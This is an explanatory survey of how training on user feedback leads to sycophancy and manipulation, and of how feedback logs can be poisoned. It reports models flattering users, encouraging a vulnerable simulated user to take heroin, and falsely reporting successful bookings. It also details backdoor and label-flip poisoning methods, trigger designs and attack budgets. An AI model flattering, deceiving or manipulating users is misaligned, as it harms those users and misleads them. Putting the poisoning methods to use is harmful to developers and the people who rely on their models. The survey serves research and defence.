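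A small change in the weight on thumbs feedback can greatly change how often a model flatters users. OpenAI's account gives no weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a candid one, the thumbs signal scores it 1.0 higher, and the total reward is the main score plus $w$ times the thumbs score. The flattering answer's total reward is then 0.1 lower than the candid one's at $w = 0.2$ and 0.1 higher at $w = 0.4$. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that exactly maximises the KL-penalised objective gives the flattering answer 27% of the time at $w = 0.2$ and 73% at $w = 0.4$.

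OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small group of users received the new model. OpenAI judges such tests by ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The A/B test therefore relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward signal, and could not show that the approval was misleading. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

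The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed "short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, OpenAI said that deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems can now block a release even when A/B tests look good, and that it would add sycophancy tests and give more weight to testers' impressions.

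The account is OpenAI's own early assessment. It doesn't include a comparison with a version of the update trained without the thumbs signal, so it can't show how much of the flattery came from that signal. It is better evidence about the tests, because OpenAI already had the favourable ratings when it released the model and still had to withdraw it within days.

### Heart reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, isolates the effect of users' reactions better because it compares three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight their training gave to those reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on an answer, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses to predict which would receive a heart. Across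 ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts.

All three new versions were also trained with a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
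|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one in the training data. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye too early, and sometimes did so turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and became more cheerful in tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128.

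Heart reactions were a poor measure of safety. Users seldom gave them to refusals, so the reward model sometimes scored valid refusals low. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier helped only marginally, and Han and colleagues left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward. They describe safety as largely maintained, but the safety score fell by a similar amount in both models trained on hearts. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

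Han and colleagues argue that hearts indicate lasting satisfaction because users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. An increase of ten percentage points in a new user's rate of hearts was correlated with 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in the second week. But people also return to products that do them no good.

### Simulated users who reward manipulation

In simulations, training harder on a reward that users can be talked into giving produced much worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, over repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, which also rated its answers. The researchers then used KTO to train the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations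 as good and bad examples, and began the next round with the updated model.

The experiments used four settings, in which users sought support for a harmful habit, advice about a risky decision, help with a booking, or agreement with their politics. The original model behaved well in nearly all of them, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The trained model told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small hit before a food critic's visit was a great idea. When the booking system returned an error that the user could not see, the model reported a successful reservation.

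In the support setting, most real users would probably not reward a model for encouraging them to take heroin. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the simulated users vulnerable and gave the model notes on each user's character. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harm in conversations with them while giving the other users appropriate advice.

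The KL-penalised objective explains why such a small share can be enough. Its exact solution sets response probabilities separately for each prompt, and the prompt includes the notes about the user. The best policy for vulnerable users is therefore the same whether they make up 2% of the population or all of it, although a smaller share gives the model fewer chances to learn it. If nothing in the prompt distinguished the two groups, the share would matter. Suppose encouragement gets a reward of +1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anyone else. At 2%, its average reward is −0.96, so training discourages it. Removing the notes may not be enough to hide the difference in practice. In tests with half the users vulnerable, the model could sometimes identify them from small differences in their first message or in their reply to its first answer.

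Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety data into every training round, but saw little improvement even when it made up 75% of the training data. They also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training, using a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point harm scale, and tested a version that trained on the vetoed conversations as bad examples. These vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was best in every case. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from lying about reservations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. When one user worried about subtitles at a film festival, it replied that watching several subtitled films could be tiring.

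Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity missed most of the harmful behaviour. Scores often stayed close to those of the original model, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference. Adding safety data improved the scores even where it didn't reduce the harmful behaviour.

The researchers chose settings where they expected bad behaviour and wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward it. Their results show what training can do if such users exist, but don't measure how common those users are. The model was also small, and a more capable one might be better at recognising vulnerable users.

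### Gains from ordinary conversations

Training on users' replies can also work well. Kleine Buening and colleagues report gains from WildChat without a reward model or any labels. Their method compares how likely the model was to write each token of an answer before and after it has read the user's next message. For the $i$-th token of the answer, the training signal is

$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

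where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives this token without the user's next message, and $q_i$ is the probability it gives the same token with that message in view. Take the user who asked for yes or no and got a full sentence. Suppose the model continues past "YES" with probability 0.40 at first, but only 0.04 once it has read the complaint. The signal is $\log 0.1 = -2.3$, so training makes the continuation less likely. If the user had changed the subject, the two probabilities would be nearly equal and training would hardly alter the model.

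WildFeedback is a selection of about 3% of WildChat, made up of conversations in which users showed dissatisfaction or asked for corrections. Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 of these conversations raised its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3 to 51.9, and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 83.9 to 85.0. Training on 14,000 random conversations raised the scores less, to 50.7 and 84.5, and lowered performance on hard maths and coding prompts from 14.0 to 13.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, rising from 37.9 to 46.1. Training it only to imitate the logged answers lowered its score to 18.9, so the improvement came from the users' replies and not from the old answers.

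The method may offer some protection against complaints about correct refusals. If the model would still refuse after reading the complaint, the training signal stays near zero. But if the complaint persuades the model, training makes it less likely to refuse the next user. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method alone cannot distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to make the model unsafe. The method can also change a model quickly. In a simulation, after 50 exchanges with one user, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time, judged by that user's style preferences. When those preferences reversed, the model adapted to the new ones, so a user who prefers agreement to accuracy might change it just as fast.

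Jin and colleagues make fuller use of complaints by having the model rewrite the answer, then using the rewrite as the preferred response in a DPO pair and the original as the rejected one. They also summarise each user's tastes from past conversations and train the model to take the summary into account. In an automated comparison with ChatGPT's original answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 32.5% of the time before this training and 52.0% after it. Ten human judges also preferred the answers it gave after the training to those it gave before.

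Much of the benefit depended on using a reward model to filter out bad rewrites and poor prompts. The gain in the automated comparison was 23.4 percentage points with filtering and only 2.5 without it. A dataset from 1,268 people also gave better results than one of equal size from ten, and Peng and colleagues found the same advantage from user variety when training reward models.

Jin and colleagues also tested feedback on mathematics. Simulated users pointed out which step of a solution was wrong without supplying the answer. After training on the corrected solutions, the model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Their feedback was always reliable because human annotators had already checked every step.

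### When approval is a good guide

The complaints that helped most were about things the user could check, such as an ignored instruction or a wrong step in a proof. Approval is less reliable when an answer's results come later, or when the answer is pleasing but not beneficial.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of timing with a shopping assistant. The assistant knows the features of three products, while the customer knows what he needs and must ask about the rest. Buying nothing is worth 0 to him, and buying something that fails to meet his requirement is worth −1. If the product does meet it, the value is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price he paid. The researchers compared ratings given straight after the conversation with ratings given after the customer has learned how the purchase turned out. Simplified, the two ratings estimate

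$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)]$$

where $U(s)$ is the value to the customer if the facts are $s$, $b$ is what he believes after talking to the assistant, and $P$ describes the facts independently of what the assistant told him. An assistant can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ by making him too optimistic. It can raise $V_{\text{later}}$ only by leading him to a better choice.

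When Liang and colleagues used simulated customers, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while the true value of the purchases fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. Training on later ratings raised both. They then had 200 people use one or the other kind of assistant. Immediate ratings averaged 3.74 out of 5 for the assistant trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained on later feedback, so a log of them would have shown no meaningful difference. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71, and 64% regretted their decision with the first assistant, against 23% with the second.

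Waiting for the outcome before collecting feedback doesn't help if the user approves of a harmful outcome, such as getting into an ex-partner's email account. Flattery raises a similar problem, because people may never find out how it harmed them. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The same answers made participants less inclined to act prosocially, which is bad for people who have no say in the rating.

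Real ratings follow a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three received more thumbs-ups than average. The classifier measured risk, not harm, and users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. But the result casts doubt on the idea that a thumbs-up means the conversation did the user good.

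Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm in a small number of conversations. In about 50, people had sent personal messages that Claude drafted for them, and many soon said they regretted it. Feedback collected a day later might have caught those mistakes. In about 50 others, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories with the model's encouragement, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still believed the theories and expressed no regret, so they would probably have given the same approval if asked again later.

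## Deliberate poisoning of feedback

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what the trained model does. How much an attacker can change depends largely on which parts of a record they control. Anyone with an account can choose prompts and vote on the answers, but the model writes those answers. A hired annotator, or someone who has broken into the database, may be able to reverse labels on existing response pairs without changing the text. A supplier of training data can write and insert whole records, including the prompt, both responses and the label.

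In security research, a backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr poisoned preference data so that a secret phrase made the model comply with harmful requests. RankPoison (2023) changed only the labels, and Best-of-Venom (2024) inserted new preference pairs.

### Prompts and votes

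In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel and colleagues studied the attacker with the least access. He phrases his requests so that the model sometimes states a falsehood and sometimes the truth, then votes for the falsehood. He needs both answers to appear because he can't vote for a falsehood the model never states, and if the model always states it, his vote teaches the model almost nothing. If the attack works, the model also states the falsehood when other people ask ordinary questions about the subject.

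The main experiment used KTO to train the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B-beta on 2,000 records. Of these, 90% were ordinary feedback and 10% promoted the claim that an invented animal exists. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. When the attacker could write the records directly, the figure was 97%. Guessing would give 50%, so the weaker version removed the model's preference for the true statement without creating a clear preference for the false one. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed.

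Answers to open questions were much harder to corrupt. When asked only what the animal was, the model returned to its original answer after training on logs of up to 5,000 records, even when 40% of them were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 records, half of them poisoned, planted content appeared in 16% of answers. An attacker who could write records, instead of only voting on them, needed just 200 to reach 93%.

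The same attack worked better when it promoted insecure code. With 200 poisoned records out of 2,000, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write such code, so the attack only had to make it do so more often, while the invented animal contradicted what the model had learned. If they are right, safety training may be more vulnerable to this attack than factual knowledge, because a model that refuses dangerous requests can often still produce the answers.

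The choice of loss also made a large difference. With DPO in place of KTO, the reported effect was 11% on the two-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, although the effect was several times smaller. Their conclusion that the weakness does not come from one particular loss is still fair.

The logs were simulated, and the researchers supplied both the planted and the truthful answer to each attack prompt. They checked separately that real models would produce the planted answer often enough to vote on; GPT-5 did so in 43% of attempts and Zephyr in 68%. They did not test the attack against the safeguards of a commercial service.

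### Labels on existing pairs

An attacker who can only reverse labels has to work with the pairs already in the log. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, calculate how much each reversal can achieve. They consider a simplified language model whose response probabilities are log-linear:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\theta^\top\psi(x,y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\theta^\top\psi(x,y')\big)}$$

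Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of numbers that describes the response. The list's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most 1. Training adjusts only the weights $\theta$.

Take pair $i$, with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and let the label $o_i$ be $+1$ if the log records a preference for $y_1$ and $-1$ if it records one for $y_2$. Write $\Delta\psi_i = \psi(x_i,y_1)-\psi(x_i,y_2)$ for the difference between the two descriptions. The sums in the denominators cancel, so the DPO margin in favour of $y_1$ is

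$$m_i = \beta\left[\theta^\top\Delta\psi_i - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x_i)}\right]$$

and the loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(o_i m_i)$. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. With the original label, the gradient is

$$g_i = -\,\sigma(-o_i m_i)\;o_i\,\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$$

Reversing the label replaces $o_i$ with $-o_i$ and gives

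$$\tilde g_i = \sigma(o_i m_i)\;o_i\,\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$$

Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$ for every $z$, the difference between the two is

$$\tilde g_i - g_i = \big[\sigma(o_i m_i)+\sigma(-o_i m_i)\big]\,o_i\,\beta\,\Delta\psi_i = o_i\,\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$$

This expression does not depend on the weights $\theta$. In the earlier example, where the model favoured refusal by a margin of 3, a correct label pushed with a weight of 0.047 and a reversed one pushed in the opposite direction with a weight of 0.953. These two numbers add up to 1 at any margin. An attacker who knows the descriptions can therefore work out the effect of every flip before training starts.

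The identity also limits what he can do with a few flips. Suppose he wants training to end at particular weights $\theta^\dagger$. Training ends where the total gradient is zero, so the flips must cancel $g^\dagger$, the gradient that the honest log would produce at $\theta^\dagger$. Each description has length at most 1, so two of them differ by at most 2, and a single flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$. The number of flips must therefore satisfy

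$$\text{flips} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

where $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert$ is the length of the target gradient. If this is 10 and $\beta = 0.1$, the attacker needs at least $10/0.2 = 50$ flips. If he will accept weights at which the gradient still has length 2, the minimum falls to 40.

He will usually need more flips than this, because the bound assumes that the responses in each flipped pair differ as much as possible and that every flip pushes in exactly the right direction. If all the flips push in the right direction but the descriptions differ by only 0.5, each flip shifts the gradient by 0.05, and he needs 200. There may also be no set of flips that works. For instance, a log with no pairs about dangerous requests may contain nothing that pushes the model towards answering them. Yang and colleagues note that deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard, so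 no known method solves every case efficiently, although approximate methods succeed in some.

Lowering $\beta$ weakens the attack much less than the formula seems to imply. At $\beta=0.05$, the same target gradient would require 100 flips. But each honest record's contribution to that gradient is also multiplied by $\beta$, so the target gradient shrinks too, and the attacker needs fewer than 100 flips.

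Training a real language model changes its internal representation of a response. Yang and colleagues show that an exact formula still gives a flipped label's effect on the gradient, but the effect depends on the model's current state, so an attacker can only estimate it in advance. The formula is also useful to defenders, and a robust loss called Trim-K uses it.

### Whole inserted records

An attacker who writes whole records can create the pairs that the log lacks. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 21 models against this kind of attack, using DPO and a short, ordinary phrase as the trigger. In one set of attacks, they altered 3% of the pairs in HH-RLHF so that the trigger would make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. In the other, they altered 5% of UltraFeedback, or 3,098 pairs, to make answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness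 or honesty.

The trigger's effect varied widely by model and subject. Averaged over the four subjects, it raised the rate of mentions by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B and by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9B. Within Llama-2-7B, the increase was 96 points for Trump and 4 for Tesla. Larger models were not consistently safer. The larger Qwen-2.5 models were mostly more vulnerable than the smaller ones, while in the Yi-1.5 family the larger model was less vulnerable.

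The trigger lowered helpfulness much more than honesty. Depending on the model, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on the scale of the reward model that graded the answers, while honesty fell by 0.2 to 12. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, the trigger lowered harmlessness by 23 points. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost exactly like models trained on clean data.

A backdoor can also respond to triggers that were never in the training data. Fu and colleagues added a year to every prompt, using 2022 or 2023 for clean records and 2024 or 2025 for poisoned ones. The trained Llama-3-8B scored about 63 for helpfulness on prompts dated 2020 to 2023, and between 27 and 32 on prompts dated 2024 to 2027. The model had learned to change its behaviour after a certain date, so a developer testing it before that date would not see the change.

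When Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share $r$ from 0.01% to 5%, the logarithm of the rate of mentions rose roughly in a straight line. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, the fitted line is

$$\log f = 143\,r - 7.4$$

where $f$ is the fraction of answers that mention the company. This gives 0.06% with no poison, 0.26% when 1% of the data is poisoned, and 4.5% when 3% is. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. The equation does imply that each additional percentage point multiplies the rate by about four, but the rate starts so low that small doses have little visible effect in this case.

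Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, found a much weaker effect with more poisoned data. They used the topic of artificial intelligence as the trigger and tried to make the model express a negative view of it unasked. After DPO training on data with 10% poisoned pairs, Pythia-2.8B expressed the planted view on 30% of new prompts about AI and Qwen2.5-7B on 7%, compared with 1% for both before training. In the same paper, attacks on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate target answers, succeeded 82% to 100% of the time with 2% to 10% of the data poisoned, though mostly on different tasks.

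Both models learned the poisoned comparisons. After training, Pythia gave the planted response a higher probability than the rejected one in 98.7% of the poisoned training pairs, and Qwen did so in 99.6%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the success rates stayed low because DPO rewards only the difference between the two responses. Suppose a model gives the planted response a probability of 0.001 and the rejected one 0.01. If training lowers these to 0.0005 and 0.00001, the planted response becomes 50 times as likely as the rejected one and the DPO loss falls. But the planted response now appears half as often as before, because probability has shifted to other answers. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so the gap between the two models may be partly chance.

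An attacker may not need wrong labels, which makes the poisoned data more likely to pass screening. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack on models that take images as input. The attack plants the attacker's intended behaviour through imperceptible changes to the images and leaves every preference label valid.

### Poison at two stages of training

The example answers used for fine-tuning and the preference data used afterwards can come from different suppliers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both stages with the same trigger, which was meant to make the model answer harmful requests. The fine-tuning data had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals, and they replaced a small share of the refusals with harmful answers.

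Clean preference training seemed to remove the backdoor. In Qwen3-1.7B, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals had no effect on the final model if the DPO data that followed was clean. When 1% of the DPO pairs were also reversed, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals was enough to make the trigger work every time. With clean fine-tuning data, reversing 1.5% of the DPO pairs made the trigger work 92.8% of the time, and reversing 2% made it work every time.

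Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker does better to split a fixed 1.5% poisoning budget between fine-tuning and DPO than to use it all on DPO. Their percentages refer to different datasets, so the budget is not a fixed number of records. Still, the result shows that about 23 poisoned fine-tuning records (0.5% of 4,500 refusals) can help a later attack.

Neither attack worked alone under RLHF with PPO. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's training pairs had almost no effect, and clean preference training suppressed the fine-tuning backdoor. Together, the attacks made the larger models, but not the smallest, comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. This is probably because PPO can only reinforce answers that the model generates. A poisoned reward model may score harmful answers highly, but this has no effect unless the model produces some, and poisoned fine-tuning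 makes it do so. A clean round of DPO between the two poisoned stages largely prevented the combined attack from working.

A developer who tests each supplier's data separately could therefore approve two datasets that together produce an unsafe model. This can happen even if the attackers do not coordinate. When Sanderson and colleagues used a different trigger in each stage, as two independent attackers might, both backdoors survived DPO to some degree, and the one planted later had the stronger effect.

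### Share or number

The poisoned share of the data is a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed. All the results below come from DPO training.

| Test | Poisoned share of pairs | Model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillel and colleagues, invented animal, open questions | 10% | Zephyr-7B | 5% |
| Wu and colleagues, negative views of AI | 10% | Qwen2.5-7B | 7% |
| Wu and colleagues, negative views of AI | 10% | Pythia-2.8B | 30% |
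| Fu and colleagues, planted names and topics | 3% | Yi-1.5-9B | 0.7 points |
| Fu and colleagues, planted names and topics | 3% | Qwen-1.5-14B | 82 points |
| Sanderson and colleagues, harmful compliance | 1.5% | Qwen3-1.7B | 92.8% |

The tests differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the share of records that are poisoned. Fu and colleagues varied this share within one experiment, but they kept the dataset size fixed, so the number of poisoned records rose with it.

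Adding clean data to a fixed amount of poison helps separate the effect of the number of poisoned records from the effect of their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues did this with false financial news, which the untrained model chose 34% of the time in a two-choice test. With 1,000 poisoned records, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 73% as the clean records grew from 2,000 to 10,000. However, their text gives the ratio of poisoned to clean records behind the 73% as 1 to 100, which would mean 100 poisoned records. In either case, adding many clean records removed little of the effect.

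The evidence from supervised training is stronger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples this attack needed changed little when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

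A theoretical result appears to point the other way. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who adds pairs to an honest log of $\bar n$ pairs, and prove that a number proportional to $\beta\bar n + \lambda$ is enough to impose a target policy on a log-linear DPO model. Here $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on moving the weights away from the reference model. Others, including Yang and colleagues, cite this as proof that the attacker's task grows in proportion to the honest data. But a number that is enough may be more than he needs. The minimum that Nika and colleagues prove has the form

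$$\text{inserted pairs} \;\ge\; C - \bar n$$

where $C$ is the number he would need if the log were empty. If $C$ is 500, the guarantee vanishes once the log contains 500 honest pairs. The subtraction allows for the possibility that honest pairs already support the attacker's aim. It also weakens their theoretical comparison of training methods, which suggests that DPO resists poisoning better than RLHF when the target is far from the reference model. That comparison relies on the same minimum, so it has no force for a large log, and in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues DPO was the easier method to poison.

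The remaining disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the honest data contains. In the theory, the attacker wants to control the model's behaviour on every prompt, so any honest record may counteract the attack. Hillel and colleagues planted one narrow claim and diluted it with unrelated general feedback. They suggest that such feedback is largely irrelevant to the poisoned behaviour and so can't cancel it.

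The earlier log of 1,000 preference pairs, 150 of them about dangerous requests, shows how both results can hold. Suppose all the honest labels on those 150 pairs favour refusal, and treat the pairs as repeats of one comparison. An attacker must then insert at least 151 pairs that favour compliance to win the majority, which is about 13% of the final log. If the log grows to 10,000 pairs with the same mix of topics, it contains 1,500 honest refusal pairs, so the attacker needs at least 1,501, still about 13%. If all 9,000 new pairs are about cooking, the attacker still needs only 151, or about 1.5% of the final log. If the attacker ties compliance to a phrase that no honest user types, the log may contain no pairs that directly counter the poisoned ones. In that case, the attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the connection.

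The flip bound leads to the same conclusion, that a model's protection depends on the amount of honest feedback about the behaviour under attack. The target gradient is a sum over the honest records, so it grows with the log if the new records oppose the attacker's aim and stays about the same if they are unrelated to it.

Unrelated data still has some effect. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a backdoor from 500 poisoned examples weakened once training batches contained fewer than one of them on average, but 1,500 examples remained effective among 400,000 clean ones. Clean data can also help the attacker, since models in that study barely learned the backdoor from poisoned examples alone.

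An attacker who needs a fixed number of poisoned records faces a much lower barrier than one who needs a fixed share of a large dataset. Poisoning 10% of a million rated conversations would take 100,000 votes, but one persistent person could cast 200. Explicit feedback is also scarce relative to a large service's traffic. At the rate reported for Meta's chatbot, a million messages produce about 1,000 hearts, so 200 more from one person would make up a sixth of the total. In a log of a million ratings, the same 200 votes would be hard to find by spot checks. A reviewer who read 1,000 records at random would have an 18% chance of seeing any of them.

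## Filtering: deciding which logged examples to learn from

A person can check only a small sample of a large log. A filter is a program that scores every record so the developer can remove or down-weight the ones most likely to do harm. It can score each record separately or score all of a user's records together.

Filters use several kinds of evidence. A safety classifier detects harmful text, whatever its label. Cross-validation finds labels that differ from the predictions of a model trained on the rest of the log, and a user's history shows whether their labels often do. Attribution methods estimate how much each record contributed to some bad behaviour of the trained model. Implicit feedback also requires a judgement about whether the user's reaction amounted to approval, and WildReward used a language model to make it.

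The developer then has to decide what to do with the records a filter flags. Suppose 20 of 100 records are wrongly labelled, and the filter flags 25 records, including 15 of those 20. Its precision, the share of flagged records that are wrongly labelled, is 15/25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of wrongly labelled records that it flags, is 15/20, or 75%.

| Treatment of flagged records | Right labels | Wrong labels | Error rate |
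|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Reverse their labels | 85 | 15 | 15% |
| Halve their weight | 75 | 12.5 | 14% |
| Remove them | 70 | 5 | 7% |

Reversing the flagged labels keeps all the data but introduces errors in the ten examples the filter flagged by mistake. If every flagged label were wrong, reversal would leave 5% of labels wrong, compared with 6% for removal.

### Judging a user's records together

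For chatbot feedback, user-level filtering goes back to SafetyMix, a benchmark by Ju and colleagues that simulates reliable users ("helpers") and users who give wrong labels ("trolls"). In the main test, half the users are trolls who reverse 80% of their labels, so about 40% of the logged labels are wrong. Each user labels about ten messages as safe or unsafe. A classifier learns from 200 of these messages, and its error rate is measured on 1,000 correctly labelled ones.

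The simplest of their filters works on single records:

1. Split the training data into several parts.
2. For each part, train a classifier on the other parts and use it to predict the labels in that one. A model that had already seen those labels might simply have memorised the wrong ones.
3. Where the prediction disagrees with the user's label, remove the record or reverse the label.
4. Train a classifier on the corrected data and use it to clean the validation set, which determines when training stops.
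5. Train the final classifier on the cleaned data.

Per-user removal uses the same predictions but calculates the share of disagreements for each user, then drops everything contributed by users whose share exceeds a threshold. The combined method drops the worst users and then removes suspicious records from the rest.

Counting disagreements by user helps because a single disagreement is weak evidence. Suppose the cross-validated model is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the users' mistakes. It will disagree with 30% of a helper's labels and 62% of a troll's. A filter that drops users with more than five disagreements in ten records removes 68% of trolls and only 5% of helpers. With 40 records per user and a limit of 18 disagreements, it removes about 98% of trolls and 1 to 2% of helpers.

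A softer method, called PURR, gives each record a score that blends its own trustworthiness with that of the user's other records:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x'} f(x')$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the cross-validated model gives to the user's label, the sum covers the user's $n$ other records, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between $f(x)$ and the average for those other records. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a record with $f = 0.6$ scores 0.75 if the user's other records average 0.9, but 0.4 if they average 0.2. A cutoff of 0.5 would keep the record in the first case and remove it in the second, even though the model gives its label the same probability in both.

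The table gives the final classifier's error rates. Soft bootstrapping keeps the records and trains on a blend of the user's label and the model's own prediction.

| Method | All helpers | Half trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 4% | 31% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% |
| Reverse suspicious labels | 6% | 23% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% |
| Remove suspicious records | 5% | 19% |
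| PURR | 4% | 15% |
| Remove suspicious users and records | 5% | 12% |
| Remove exactly the bad records | 4% | 8% |

Removing whole users did worse than removing single records because these trolls also gave some correct labels. The combined method was also best or tied for best against four other kinds of troll. However, no method beat standard training against trolls who submit only disguised unsafe messages and mark them safe.

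Even the combined method was imprecise. It caught 83% of the bad records, but only 54% of what it removed was bad. At those rates, it would remove about 123 of the 200 records and leave 77, about 14 of them wrong. The filtering was still worthwhile, despite discarding nearly half of the good labels, because it cut the error rate in the data from 40% to about 18%.

### A real chatbot's users

Meta planned to filter by user when it opened its BlenderBot 3 chatbot to the American public in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a page where users could give any message a thumbs up or thumbs down and, after a thumbs down, say whether the message was off topic, nonsensical, rude, spam or something else.

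Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages in one sample to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. Ju and colleagues tested PURR on 527 human messages, using a safety classifier's score to measure trustworthiness. Scores that took the user's other messages into account identified poor messages more accurately than scores based on each message alone. However, the test included no thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so it doesn't show whether the method can find wrong feedback.

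In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) tried this filtering on 94,428 thumbs ratings. Dropping users who disagreed too often with a cross-validated model raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%, a far smaller gain than in the simulation.

There may have been little deliberate mislabelling to remove, since people who insult a chatbot can still rate it honestly. The researchers classed 26% of the conversations as adversarial, meaning that a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. Crowdworkers agreed that 81% of the responses with a thumbs up in these conversations were good, compared with 92% in ordinary conversations.

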